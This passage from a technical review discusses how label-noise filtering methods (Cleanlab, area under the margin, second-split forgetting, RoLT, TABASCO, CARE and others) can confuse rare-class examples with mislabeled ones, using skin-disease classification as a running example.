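| Head | 0.60 | 0.35 | Keeps | Flags (counts as tail) |

The counting rule does not count the first two tail examples as mislabeled because their head probabilities, 0.60 and 0.70, are below the model's average of 0.90 on the head class. As the last example shows, a low tail threshold makes it easier to find tail examples mislabeled as head, but it can also cause correctly labeled head examples to be counted as mislabeled. Cleanlab leaves such examples out of its count of label issues when the recorded label has the highest probability.

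The third example could still be a correctly labeled photograph of mycosis fungoides that looks like eczema. The thresholds adjust for the model's average confidence in each class, but this example is unusual within its class. Northcutt's proof that the method finds label errors exactly assumes an ideal model, which gives every true member of a class the same probabilities, so no correctly labeled example is harder than any other. A second proof allows errors in the probabilities for individual examples, as long as they don't put a probability on the wrong side of its threshold. A correctly labeled tail example with a head probability of 0.92 breaks that condition.

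The tail threshold can also be low either because the class is hard to recognize or because many of its examples are mislabeled. If 100 correct tail examples average 0.50 and 100 mislabeled ones average 0.10, the threshold is 0.30. A class with 200 correct but difficult examples that average 0.30 has the same threshold.

Cleanlab's default method is pruning by noise rate, not the counting rule alone, according to the documentation of its *filter* module. This method uses the counts to estimate how many errors there are and then removes about that many examples. Suppose the counting rule counts 60 of the 200 tail-labeled examples as tail and 20 as head, and leaves out the other 120. A quarter of the counted examples look wrong, so the method estimates 50 errors in the whole class. It then ranks the tail-labeled examples by how far the head probability exceeds the tail probability and can remove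 the top 50, including some that the counting rule would have kept. The first example in the table could be one of them.

This scaling assumes that the uncounted examples have the same error rate as the counted ones, which is a strong assumption for a rare class with many uncertain predictions. Cleanlab has a setting for the minimum number of examples to leave in each class and recommends it for datasets with rare classes. The default of 1 only prevents a class from disappearing completely. Users can also choose how many examples to remove from each class.

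Northcutt gives the remaining examples of a class more weight in training to make up for lost data. The weight is the estimated number of true members divided by the estimated number of correctly labeled ones. If a class has an estimated 200 true members, 150 of them correctly labeled, each remaining example gets a weight of 1.33. This makes up for members mislabeled as other classes, but not for correct examples that the filter removed by mistake, because the estimate counts those as errors.

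### Estimates from twenty examples

Class-specific cut-offs protect tail classes only if the filter can estimate those cut-offs reliably, and a tail class may have just 20 examples. If the probabilities of the recorded label have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their average is 0.25/√20, or about 0.056. A cut-off of 0.30 could then easily have been anywhere between 0.19 and 0.41 with a different sample. For a class with 10,000 examples, the range is only 0.005 on either side. Four-fold cross-validation makes the estimate for the tail class even less reliable, because each model trains on only about 15 of its examples. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups within a class would have to be estimated from even smaller samples.

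Mixture models need even more data. A two-part mixture has five numbers to estimate: two centers, two widths and the share of examples in one of the groups. If two of the 20 labels are wrong, the center and width of the high-loss curve depend mainly on two examples. A curve can also shrink onto a single example, because the fit improves without limit as the curve gets narrower. Software has to set a minimum width to prevent this. The model also has two groups even when every label is correct, so it may split 20 correct examples into easy and hard ones and flag the hard ones.

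Even a quota based on the right error rate would often be wrong for such a small class. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a class of 20 has two errors on average, but it has none about 12% of the time and four or more about 13% of the time. Northcutt notes that small classes also limit precision. In a class of five examples, the closest a method can get to a noise rate of 39% is to remove two.

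Some researchers add errors on purpose so that they don't have to estimate the cut-off from the suspect examples alone. In their work on entropy, Li and colleagues move a random sample into a made-up class and use the sample's average score as the cut-off. With N examples in K classes, the sample has N/(K + 1) examples, which makes the made-up class about as large as an average real one. On Fitzpatrick17k, this would be about 144 images, more than the smallest conditions have. The cut-off would be steadier than one based on 20 examples, but most of the sample would come from common conditions, so the cut-off would mainly reflect mislabeled images of those conditions. Li and colleagues also use a single cut-off for all classes, and they call the approach partly heuristic.

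*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (2026) also sets its cut-off from examples with known errors. The task is to find the rare occasions when a car's automatic emergency braking triggered late or without cause. The method looks for errors among events labeled as correct braking, the common type, some of which may be mislabeled rare events. A filter that searches only the majority label cannot delete correct examples with the minority label, but it leaves any errors among them in place.

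### What the 2025 benchmark tested

In their benchmark, Pickler and colleagues compared scores separately from cut-offs. In 17 tests on image and tabular data, they let each method flag exactly as many examples as there were errors and measured the share of errors it missed. At this setting, a method flags one correct example for every error it misses.

The most reliable score averages a model's predicted probabilities over all passes through the data, then subtracts the recorded class's average from the highest average among the other classes. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the labels changed to one particular wrong class, this score missed 18% of the errors, compared with 49% for the loss at the end of training. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with 38% wrong labels, it missed 28%, compared with 32% for the loss. It would therefore flag about 18% of the correct labels in Clothing1M.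 Using predictions from models that had not been trained on the example did not consistently help.

Pickler and colleagues also compared this averaged score with confident learning, using each to flag the number of examples that confident learning's own cut-offs select. The averaged score missed fewer errors in every comparison. On Food-101N, a dataset of photographs of 101 kinds of food, it missed 40% of the errors, while confident learning missed 68%.

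We can learn little about rare classes from these results, because Pickler and colleagues did not vary the imbalance ratio. They also removed most of the imbalance from one dataset of about 285,000 card transactions by taking only 1,476, with one fraud for every two legitimate payments. If they kept all the frauds, the imbalance ratio fell from almost 580 to 2. Confident learning's per-class thresholds have less to correct when classes are similar in size, so the method might compare better on imbalanced data. The averaged score might do worse there, because networks learn tail classes late and the average includes early passes, when correct tail labels have low probabilities.

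The benchmark also assumes that an expert correctly relabels everything a method flags. A false alarm then takes some of the expert's time but loses no data, whichever class it comes from. In one Clothing1M class, with 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, most of the methods did no better than chance, which suggests that they can fail when most of a class's labels are wrong.

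## Telling rare from mislabeled by how a model learns and forgets

The averaged score that did best in that benchmark uses the model's predictions from every pass through the data. Researchers call the record of these predictions for one example its *training dynamics*. This record holds more information than a single loss, because two pictures with the same loss after ten passes may have very different losses over the next fifty.

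Given enough passes, though, a large network fits both rare examples and errors, and it may have to memorize both. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with uneven class sizes. With a training penalty that stops memorization, the network did not learn classes with fewer than 80 images. The penalty improved results on larger classes only some of the time. A filter therefore can't treat memorization itself as a sign of a wrong label. It has to compare how soon the network fits each example, or how easily the network forgets it.

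### Scores that add up a whole training run

*Area under the margin* is a widely used score of this kind. In each training pass, the margin is the network's raw output for the recorded label, before conversion to probabilities, minus its highest output for any other class. The score is the average margin over all passes, and a low score suggests a labeling error. A truck labeled "frog" has a negative margin for most of training because the correctly labeled trucks keep pushing the network toward "truck". A hard but correctly labeled example may also start with a negative margin, but its average recovers if the network learns it early enough.

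Seedat and colleagues compared 13 measures of hardness and found that area under the margin and other measures based on the model's confidence during training worked best overall. But they tested one kind of hardness at a time. A measure did well if it ranked mislabeled examples above ordinary ones in one test and atypical examples above ordinary ones in another. A filter that removes the examples ranked highest by such a measure can therefore discard atypical examples along with mislabeled ones. The researchers also created their atypical examples by shifting or magnifying ordinary images, rather than drawing them from rare classes.

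In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a score that tries to separate rare examples from mislabeled ones. It uses entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. The score adds up the entropy from each pass, counting it as positive if the network's top class matches the recorded label and as negative if it doesn't. Suppose the network's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in every pass, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If the network favors eczema for 60 passes and then mycosis fungoides for 90, a picture correctly labeled mycosis fungoides scores +15. A mislabeled picture scores −75 if the network disagrees with its label in all 150 passes.

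This score beat area under the margin on both real and artificial errors. Li and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the method flags. On CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, the new score had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for area under the margin. On skin lesions with 10% realistic artificial noise, the figures were only 0.48 and 0.43. If the two shares in F1 were equal, more than half of the flagged lesions would be correctly labeled.

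Signed entropy also, oddly, ranks a label as more suspect when the network predicts a different one with low confidence than when it does so with high confidence. A picture that gets 0.99 for eczema and 0.01 for its recorded label adds only −0.06 per pass, while one at 0.8 and 0.2 adds −0.50. This could hurt rare examples, because the network is likely to make low-confidence predictions for correctly labeled pictures of a rare disease.

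Li and colleagues argue that their method does not remove minority patterns disproportionately. On prostate tissue with 50% noise, the smallest class had the lowest false removal rate, 13.7%, compared with 21.6% to 25.9% for the other three. But the imbalance ratio was only about 1.7, and the smallest class was benign tissue, while the others were neighboring grades of cancer. False removal rates for each class in their skin lesion data, where class sizes are far more uneven, would be better evidence.

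### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, looked at what happens when a network stops training on an example. They split the data at random into two equal halves and train a network on the first half until it predicts every recorded label there, right or wrong. They then continue training the same network on the second half alone, and after each pass they check which first-half labels it still predicts. This gives two times for each first-half example:

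learning time = the first pass on the first half from which the network always predicts the recorded label

forgetting time = the first pass on the second half from which the network never again predicts the recorded label

If the network predicts an example's label after passes 1, 2 and 4 on the second half but never afterward, its forgetting time is 5. An example whose label the network still predicts after the last pass has no forgetting time. A short forgetting time suggests that the example is mislabeled.

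The network forgets mislabeled examples faster because the second half contains many correctly labeled pictures of the same things. A truck labeled "frog" in the first half resembles hundreds of trucks labeled "truck" in the second, and each training step on those trucks also moves the network's prediction for the mislabeled one toward "truck". A correctly labeled rare example resembles little in the second half, so training there hardly affects its prediction and the network forgets it slowly.

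Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model. They assume that the typical features of different groups have nothing in common, and that the second half contains no rare or mislabeled examples. For a period, the model has then dropped the wrong label but still predicts the rare example correctly. Training on the second half adds random drift to the rare prediction, without pushing it in any particular direction. With unlimited training the model forgets the rare example too, so a user has to stop before that happens.

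### How well forgetting time finds errors

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random in both halves. They evaluated each score by its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabeled example ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Forgetting time reached 0.94. They reported 0.58 to 0.90 for the measures from first-half training, but their detailed results include one such measure that did slightly better than forgetting time.

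| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of times the network forgets the example during first-half training | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Number of first-half passes with the recorded label predicted | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Total confidence in the recorded label over first-half training | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
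| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

For finding random errors, forgetting time is about as good as the best scores from ordinary training, and combining it with learning time helps further. Its advantage is clearer in which examples it keeps. When Maini and colleagues removed the images that the network forgot earliest from the noisy CIFAR-10 set, test accuracy improved. Removing the images it learned most slowly did little better than random removal, and much worse when they removed many. They conclude that slow-learned examples are often important, such as rare cases that the network has to memorize.

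A high AUC does not guarantee that a filter will keep rare examples. If they make up 2% of the correct examples and all of them rank as more suspect than every error, the AUC falls by no more than 0.02. Maini and colleagues therefore tested rarity separately. They used CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, such as flowers, made up of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. They trained networks to predict the broader classes, keeping 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images of the five kinds in each, and varied which kinds were rare over 20 runs. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the subgroup, but forgetting time had almost no relation to it.

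This result is encouraging for rare subgroups inside a large class, but a rare class with its own label is a harder case. A network that has learned what flowers look like can keep predicting "flower" for an uncommon orchid. Mycosis fungoides is its own class, so the network can't learn its label from the examples of a larger one. The subgroup test also contained no added label errors, so it did not directly compare rare examples with mislabeled ones.

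### Look-alikes and unusual backgrounds

The proof assumes that groups have nothing in common, which is badly wrong for mycosis fungoides and eczema. If the dataset has 600 pictures of eczema and 50 of mycosis fungoides, the second half contains about 300 and 25. Training on the 300 moves the predictions for similar-looking pictures toward eczema, including correctly labeled pictures of mycosis fungoides from the first half. Training on the 25 has the opposite effect, but it may not be enough. The network could then forget a correct rare label for the same reason it forgets a wrong one.

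Maini and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a network to tell horses from airplanes. While training on the second half of the data, the network quickly forgot airplanes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones. The labels were correct, but the network had relied on the background. Forgetting is a useful way to find such weaknesses, as the researchers propose, but a filter that deleted the earliest-forgotten pictures would remove the examples that could teach the network not to rely on the background.

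Recent evidence also suggests that resemblance between classes affects forgetting more than class size does. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) took pretrained image models, trained them further on new data in the ordinary way, without splitting it into halves, and recorded when they forgot examples. In a set of retinal scans, the smallest class had 19 training images, and one of the models never forgot 87.5% of them once it had learned them. For a class with 72 images, the figure was 34.2%. Among 200 bird species, those forgotten most included the California gull and Forster's tern, which have close look-alikes, while the network hardly ever forgot the blue jay.

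Daga and Ramu did not measure resemblance, so that explanation is still a conjecture. They also sampled the small classes of retinal scans more often in training, which could have hidden an effect of class size. The bird classes needed no such correction, but they were all about the same size.

### Splitting a class of twenty

Splitting the data leaves a class of 20 with about ten examples in each half. In a random split, one half gets six or fewer about 12% of the time, although splitting each class separately would prevent that. The final model can still train on everything the filter keeps, but the scores come from a network that has seen only about ten examples of the class, fewer than the 16 per half in the smallest subgroups of the CIFAR-100 test. The procedure also scores only the first half, so a user has to swap the halves and run it again to score the second half.

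Scores for so few examples need to be stable, and the evidence that they are is mixed. Maini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between forgetting times from runs with different random starts, and 0.63 between different kinds of network. For their own measure of forgetting, Daga and Ramu found rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs, and 0.19 to 0.30 between two kinds of network. The measures differ, so the second result isn't a failed replication of the first, but the low correlations are still a good reason to average several runs before deleting one of 20 images.

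Such averaging requires matching each image correctly across runs. In an earlier version of their study, Daga and Ramu concluded that forgetting was not reproducible at all, because they had matched images by their position in the dataset, which differed between runs. They reversed the conclusion after matching images by file name. Second-split forgetting also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If the rate is very low, the network can learn the second half without forgetting the first, and if the rate is very high, the network may forget everything.

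### Giving seldom-selected examples a trial

Co-teaching can shut a rare class out of training, as it did with two kinds of skin lesion in DermaMNIST. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* tries to prevent this. It keeps Co-teaching's two networks and its schedule for how many examples to drop, but it changes the ranking. In simplified form, each example gets

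adjusted loss = average recent loss − c/√n

where n is the number of times that the network has selected the example in recent passes and c sets the size of the bonus. The networks train on the examples with the lowest adjusted losses. Averaging over several passes evens out chance swings, and the method also limits the influence of unusually large losses on the average.

This example uses c = 1.8, a large value that makes the effect easy to see. An eczema picture with an average loss of 0.3 that the network has selected nine times has an adjusted loss of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. A mycosis fungoides picture with a loss of 1.4 and only one selection has an adjusted loss of 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, so it ranks ahead and enters training. After four selections, its bonus has shrunk to 0.9. If its loss has fallen to 0.4 by then, its adjusted loss is −0.5 and it stays, but if its loss is still 1.4, its adjusted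 loss is 0.5 and it drops out.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits after cutting the digits 0 to 4 to 1% of their usual number, so that these five classes together made up about 1% of the images. With 10% label noise, the rare labels made up 0.09% of the examples Co-teaching selected, and between 0.04% and 0.13% for the five existing methods compared. The new method raised this to 0.60%, which is more than half of the rare classes' proportional share, compared with about a tenth for Co-teaching. The new method's test accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points higher than that of the existing methods. On a similar set of clothing images, it was about five points higher.

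These shares count all selected examples with a rare label, including any that are mislabeled. The gain in accuracy suggests many of the labels were correct, but digits are easy to tell apart. The trial is also a weak test for look-alikes, because the network can memorize a mislabeled picture when it trains on it, and the loss on that picture then falls too. The researchers keep the bonus small at first for this reason.

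A user also has to choose the size of the bonus and supply the noise rate, unless the rate can be estimated. The researchers chose the bonus using held-out data with the same kind of errors as the training data. If the held-out data is as uneven as the training set, a rare class will have little influence on the choice. When only 1% of the held-out examples are rare, a bonus that raises accuracy on them from 40% to 80% adds just 0.4 points to overall accuracy.

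### Comparing learning curves with known examples

A filter could also learn from examples whose problems are already known. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) build small *probe sets* of 250 training examples each. One set contains typical examples, another atypical ones, and another examples given random labels. Further sets include images with added visual noise. The researchers train the network on these sets along with the rest of the data and record every example's loss after each pass.

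An example's learning curve is its sequence of losses. For an example of unknown type, the method finds the 20 probe examples with the most similar curves. If 14 of them are atypical and 6 have random labels, it gives the example a 70% probability of being atypical and a 30% probability of being mislabeled. A filter could then delete the examples that are probably mislabeled and keep those that are probably atypical, even if their final losses are the same.

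Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on more ImageNet examples whose type was known. It picked the correct type out of four 81.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These four types had the most distinct curves, and adding two more types lowered the accuracy to about 78%. They acknowledge that the method depends on the curves being separable.

The method also depends on what is in the probe sets. For the atypical set, Siddiqui and colleagues chose the images whose labels networks were least likely to predict when they had not trained on those images. Many such images are probably mislabeled, as were most of the ImageNet images that every classifier in Guo's comparison got wrong. If the atypical set contains many mislabeled images, the method will classify other mislabeled images as atypical and keep them. Someone would need to check the labels in that set by hand.

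The random-label set has the opposite problem, because its errors are easier to find than real ones. Seedat and colleagues found that most measures detect uniform errors much more easily than errors that depend on what the image shows. When Li and colleagues tested area under the margin on skin lesions with half the labels wrong, its F1 was 0.82 for uniform errors and 0.71 for errors that imitated a classifier's own confusions. A memo labeled as a letter may have a learning curve closer to an unusual letter's than to that of a page with a random label. Probe sets with realistic errors, such as eczema pictures deliberately labeled mycosis fungoides, should work better.

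Known examples of a minority group can also help to find others. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on two standard datasets, one of which shows water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The minority examples in that dataset are the birds on the wrong background. The method found minority examples at least as well as an approach that assumes they are the ones the network has not yet fitted. For this test, it used a complete validation set with group labels instead of 250 examples per type. A rare disease may have only ten pictures with confirmed labels to spare as probes. At most ten of the 20 nearest curves could then belong to that type, so its estimated probability could never exceed 50%.

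### Uncommon things with wrong labels

All three methods could miss an error like the Sister Mary Joseph's nodule labeled as stasis edema. Second-split forgetting exposes a wrong label when the second half contains plenty of correctly labeled examples of what the picture shows, but for an uncommon condition there may be none. In the linear model, training on the second half would then affect the prediction for this picture in the same way whether its label was right or wrong, so its forgetting time could not reveal the error. Maini and colleagues did not test this case in their artificial dataset, where they mislabeled only examples from common groups.

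The trial method might keep the nodule as well, since the network could memorize it after a few selections and few other pictures would contradict its label. Probe sets could help only if they included uncommon conditions with wrong labels, but the random-label set is a random sample and would contain mostly common conditions. Seedat and colleagues suggest future research on examples with several kinds of hardness at once.

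## Telling rare from mislabeled by similarity and outside knowledge

A filter can measure how closely an example resembles others with the same label, rather than how much probability a model assigns to that label. It compares their *embeddings*, the vectors of numbers a network uses to represent examples before its final layer classifies them. Similar examples have embeddings that lie close together. Suppose the mycosis fungoides pictures form a small cluster next to a large cluster of eczema pictures. The network may still classify many of the mycosis fungoides pictures as eczema, because eczema is twelve times as common. But a correctly labeled picture lies near the other pictures labeled mycosis fungoides, and the number of eczema pictures doesn't affect that distance.

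Wei and colleagues found that a network's embeddings can contain information about tail classes that is missing from its predictions. A classifier that assigned each image to the class with the nearest center recognized tail classes much more often than the network's final layer did.

### Distance from the center of a class

RoLT, the method that Wei and colleagues developed, begins by averaging the embeddings of all n_k examples labeled k. It rescales the result to length 1 and uses it as the *prototype* of the class:

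c_k = normalize[(1/n_k) × Σ f(x)], summed over all examples x with recorded label k

where f(x) is the embedding of x. The score of an example is its squared distance from the prototype of its recorded class:

d(x) = ‖f(x) − c_k‖²

RoLT then fits a separate two-part mixture to the distances in each class. It keeps an example if the curve for short distances is higher at d(x) than the curve for long ones, and flags it otherwise. DivideMix multiplies each curve by its share of the examples before comparing them, but RoLT does not. When most labels are correct, omitting this step moves RoLT's cut-off closer to the prototype, so it flags more examples.

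The first prototype includes the mislabeled examples, which pull it away from the true center. RoLT therefore computes a second prototype from the examples it kept, measures all the distances again and makes a new split.

RoLT keeps flagged examples in training but gives them soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. The recorded label, the network's prediction and the class with the nearest prototype each get a quarter of the probability, and the last quarter is divided equally among all classes. Suppose RoLT wrongly flags a correctly labeled picture of mycosis fungoides in a dataset with four diseases. If the network predicts eczema but the nearest prototype is mycosis fungoides, the soft label is 9/16 mycosis fungoides and 5/16 eczema. If the nearest prototype is also eczema, the two figures swap, and the correct disease still keeps almost a third of the probability.

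Wei and colleagues tested the distances on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. They calculated the AUC for each class and averaged it over classes of similar size. The last column of the table converts the AUC into a false removal rate, assuming that the distances of correct and mislabeled examples follow bell curves of equal width and that the cut-off lies halfway between their centers. Under these assumptions, the share of mislabeled examples the filter misses would equal the share of correct examples it removes.

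| Label noise | Images in class | AUC | Implied false removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 100 | 95.2 | 12% |
| 20% | 20 to 100 | 93.4 | 14% |
| 20% | Fewer than 20 | 82.8 | 25% |
| 50% | More than 100 | 92.0 | 16% |
| 50% | 20 to 100 | 87.4 | 21% |
| 50% | Fewer than 20 | 73.6 | 33% |

Distance is informative even in the smallest classes, where Wei and colleagues had concluded that loss does not reflect the chance of an error. It narrows the gap in AUC between large and small classes, but the gap is still 12 points at 20% noise and 18 points at 50%. A small class would lose about twice the share of its correct examples that a large class would. Wei and colleagues give no matching AUCs for loss, so we can't tell how much the gap narrowed.

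Replacing only DivideMix's filter with RoLT's shows more directly how much distance helps. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 40% of labels changed to similar classes, accuracy at the end of training rose from 32.7% to 54.1%.

The soft labels helped with small classes too. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, Wei and colleagues also gave tail classes more weight in training. Replacing flagged labels with the network's predictions lowered accuracy on the smallest classes from 3.4% to 2.3%, while soft labels raised it to 6.2%. Even with soft labels, the network got almost every image from those classes wrong, while its accuracy on the largest classes was 30.9%.

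### When the center is in the wrong place

A prototype works best if the correct examples of a class form one cluster and outnumber any cluster of errors. If a class has 50 pictures whose embeddings lie on a line, with 40 at position 0 and 10 at position 10, their average is 2 and the squared distances from it are 4 and 64. The filter flags the 10 pictures, even if their labels are correct. The refined prototype is then at 0, and the squared distances become 0 and 100, so the split looks even clearer.

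If the 10 pictures are mislabeled, the filter has worked perfectly. But all 50 labels could be correct, with the 40 pictures showing mycosis fungoides on light skin and the 10 showing it on dark skin. The filter would then flag every picture of the disease on dark skin. Or the 40 could be mislabeled pictures of eczema and the 10 could be the only true cases, and the filter would flag every correct label. The distances are the same in all three datasets, so no distance cut-off can be right for all of them. Refinement makes the two mistakes worse, because it moves the prototype further toward the larger cluster.

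More prototypes per class might help when a class is varied. On Clothing1M, *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels* (2019) reports accuracy about two percentage points higher with two prototypes than with one. But the method chose them from a sample of about 1,400 images per class. A class of 20 images would have only about ten per prototype, and a cluster of mislabeled images could get its own prototype.

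A filter can instead compare each example with its nearest neighbors, so a class doesn't need a center. *LEMoN* (2024) searches for neighbors among both images and label texts, using embeddings from a pretrained model. Ten pictures of mycosis fungoides on dark skin could then support one another's labels, but so could ten similar eczema pictures with the same wrong label. On four classification datasets, LEMoN matched or beat other methods that need no classifier training. Two scores that do require training, area under the margin and one other, beat most of the training-free methods, especially on CIFAR-100, but LEMoN beat both scores on two of the datasets.

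### TABASCO's two measures

Lu and colleagues designed TABASCO to handle tail classes in which wrong labels outnumber correct ones. They describe the quality of a class's prototype by the class's *purity*, which is the share of examples with that label that belong to the most common true class among them. They criticize RoLT for averaging all the examples with a label, because the average is a poor center when purity is low.

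One of TABASCO's two measures uses predictions. It multiplies the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which depends only on the probability of the recorded label, by the ratio

highest probability of any class / probability of the recorded label

The same ratio for the average prediction in the class sets an upper limit. Suppose the network gives two pictures labeled "frog" a probability of 0.1 each for that label. If it gives the first a probability of 0.8 for "truck", that picture's ratio is 8. If the highest probability for the second is 0.2, its ratio is 2. The first picture is therefore more suspect than the second, for which the network has no clear prediction. Signed entropy tends to rank such pictures in the opposite order. The method works well when errors come from many different classes, but it doesn't protect a mycosis fungoides picture that the network confidently classifies as eczema.

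The second measure is meant for errors that mostly come from one class. It is the similarity between an example's embedding and an adjusted class center. For each label, TABASCO finds the class that the network gives the highest average probability across the examples with that label. It then averages only the examples with an especially high probability for that class. The resulting center is purer but may belong to the wrong class, so TABASCO needs another step to decide which examples to keep.

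Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of eczema, 100 of them mislabeled as mycosis fungoides, and 50 correctly labeled pictures of mycosis fungoides. Two thirds of the pictures labeled mycosis fungoides show eczema, so their adjusted center is almost the same as the eczema center. When two centers are this close, TABASCO treats the one based on fewer pictures as representing mislabeled pictures. It therefore keeps the pictures far from the mycosis fungoides center, which are the 50 true cases. A filter that kept the pictures nearest that center would keep the mislabeled eczema pictures and discard the true cases.

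The rule assumes that fewer than half of a class's true members carry the same wrong label. It also requires embeddings that separate the two diseases. If they don't, a center of true mycosis fungoides pictures could also lie close to the eczema center, and TABASCO would then discard the most typical cases of the disease and keep the outliers.

For each class, TABASCO uses whichever measure separates the examples better. In a CIFAR-10 tail class with a purity of 53%, Lu and colleagues show that similarity to the adjusted center separated correct from mislabeled images, while similarity to an ordinary center hardly did. With an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% of labels changed to one particular wrong class, TABASCO reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.3% for RoLT. Some of this difference may come from training after selection, when TABASCO uses flagged images as unlabeled data.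 A more controlled test of the first measure alone, with randomly assigned errors, showed gains of only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Training the filter on three versions of the data

H2E tries to correct for unusual contexts as well as class size. Its score is the confidence of a specially trained classifier, which Yi and colleagues call a noise identifier. The classifier first adjusts its output for each class:

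adjusted output = original output − w × log(class's share of the data)

where w is a weight that the method learns. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so this raises the output for rare classes. With 600 eczema pictures, 50 of mycosis fungoides and a weight of 1, the adjustment exactly offsets the ratio of 12 to 1.

To deal with context, H2E trains the classifier on three versions of the dataset. One keeps the original class sizes, another samples all classes equally often, and the third samples rare classes most often. A technique called invariant risk minimization pushes the classifier toward a solution that works as well as possible on all three. If some background helps only when eczema dominates the data, relying on it should hurt results on the other versions. H2E also alters the images to a different degree in each version, partly because images from rare classes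 would otherwise appear as many identical copies.

This may not help with contexts that are rare within a class. If 2 of the 50 mycosis fungoides pictures show dark skin, sampling the class more often repeats those two pictures but leaves their share of the class at 4%. Only the changes to the images can add variety within the class, but flipping or cropping a photograph doesn't change the patient's skin color.

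At this stage, H2E keeps suspect images in the training set. It blends pairs of images and their labels, giving a larger share to the image with the more credible label. Wrongly flagging a rare example therefore reduces its influence without removing it. Later, when training the final classifier, H2E gives a fixed weight, chosen by the user, to images whose labels disagree with the noise identifier's top class.

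One test used 100 ImageNet classes with real errors from the web and an imbalance ratio of 20. On the smallest quarter of the classes, H2E was about 20 points more accurate than MentorMix, a method for noisy labels, and about 8 points more accurate than LDAM, a method for uneven classes. The benefit was less consistent on a set of ten easily confused animals. H2E beat LDAM at imbalance ratios of 20 and 50 but had slightly lower overall accuracy at 100 (66.6% compared with 68.2%).

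### Avoiding a verdict on each label

RoLT and TABASCO measure similarity with a network trained on wrong labels and uneven classes. *Addressing Long-Tail Noisy Label Learning Problems* (Wu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) reduces this dependence with contrastive learning, which uses no labels. The network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings and to keep different images apart. Wrong labels can't distort these embeddings, but the training includes no signal that a slight difference between two rashes matters more than a difference in lighting.

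A classifier then uses the embeddings to predict labels. If its prediction agrees with the recorded label, the label stays. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues add a bonus for the recorded label to the classifier's scores and rescale the result. The bonus is the score for that label multiplied by

rarity = exp(−h²/0.04)

where h is the class's share of the dataset. For mycosis fungoides, with 50 of 650 pictures, the rarity is 0.86. If a correctly labeled picture scores 0.8 for eczema and 0.2 for mycosis fungoides, its new label is 68% eczema and 32% mycosis fungoides. The bonus preserves more of the correct label, but the picture still mainly teaches the network the wrong disease. The formula also does little when there are many classes. If the largest class makes up 5% of the data, its rarity is 0.94, almost the same as the 1.0 for the very smallest class.

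Hong and colleagues instead combine two ordinary models, one trained to handle noisy labels and the other to handle uneven class sizes. Their method, D-SINK, gives each image a soft label close to the first model's prediction, while making the labels across the whole dataset add up to the class totals that the second model predicts. Suppose the first model's predictions add up to only 20 mycosis fungoides pictures and the second model's to 50. D-SINK then has to move the equivalent of 30 pictures from eczema to mycosis fungoides, and it changes the labels where this conflicts least with the first model's predictions. This can stop a rare class from disappearing, but a correct total doesn't guarantee that the right pictures get the label.

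### Asking a pretrained model

Several recent methods use knowledge from outside the dataset, often from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text from the web. CLIP produces embeddings for both images and text, so a user can classify a photograph by finding the class name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. These predictions don't use the dataset's labels, so its label errors and class sizes can't affect them.

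*CARE* combines three sources of evidence, which it calls experts: the recorded label, CLIP's comparison between the image and the class names, and a version of CLIP's image model trained on the noisy dataset. For both model-based sources, the method considers only the K most probable classes, where K is roughly the fourth root of the class's current size, so K is 4 for a class of 600 images and 2 for a class of 50. Rare classes get a shorter list because they have few true members, and a longer list would mostly add images that don't belong to them.

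In each pass through the data, the recorded label gets one point, and the other two sources add their probabilities for the classes on their lists. The class with the highest running total becomes the new label. Suppose a picture is labeled mycosis fungoides, but the text comparison gives eczema a probability of 0.6 and the image model gives it 0.7. Eczema gains 1.3 points per pass and overtakes the recorded label after a few passes. If the image model gave eczema only 0.3, eczema would gain 0.9 points per pass and never overtake the label. One source can't change a label by itself, because its probability is always below 1.

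In a test on CIFAR-100 with half of all labels wrong, 72.8% of labels in tail classes were wrong at the start, compared with 36.0% in head classes, as expected when errors are spread evenly across large and small classes. Correcting labels with CARE reduced the share of wrong labels in tail classes to 53.3% and raised accuracy on those classes from 72.3% to 77.3%, while accuracy on head classes fell from 83.4% to 81.8%.

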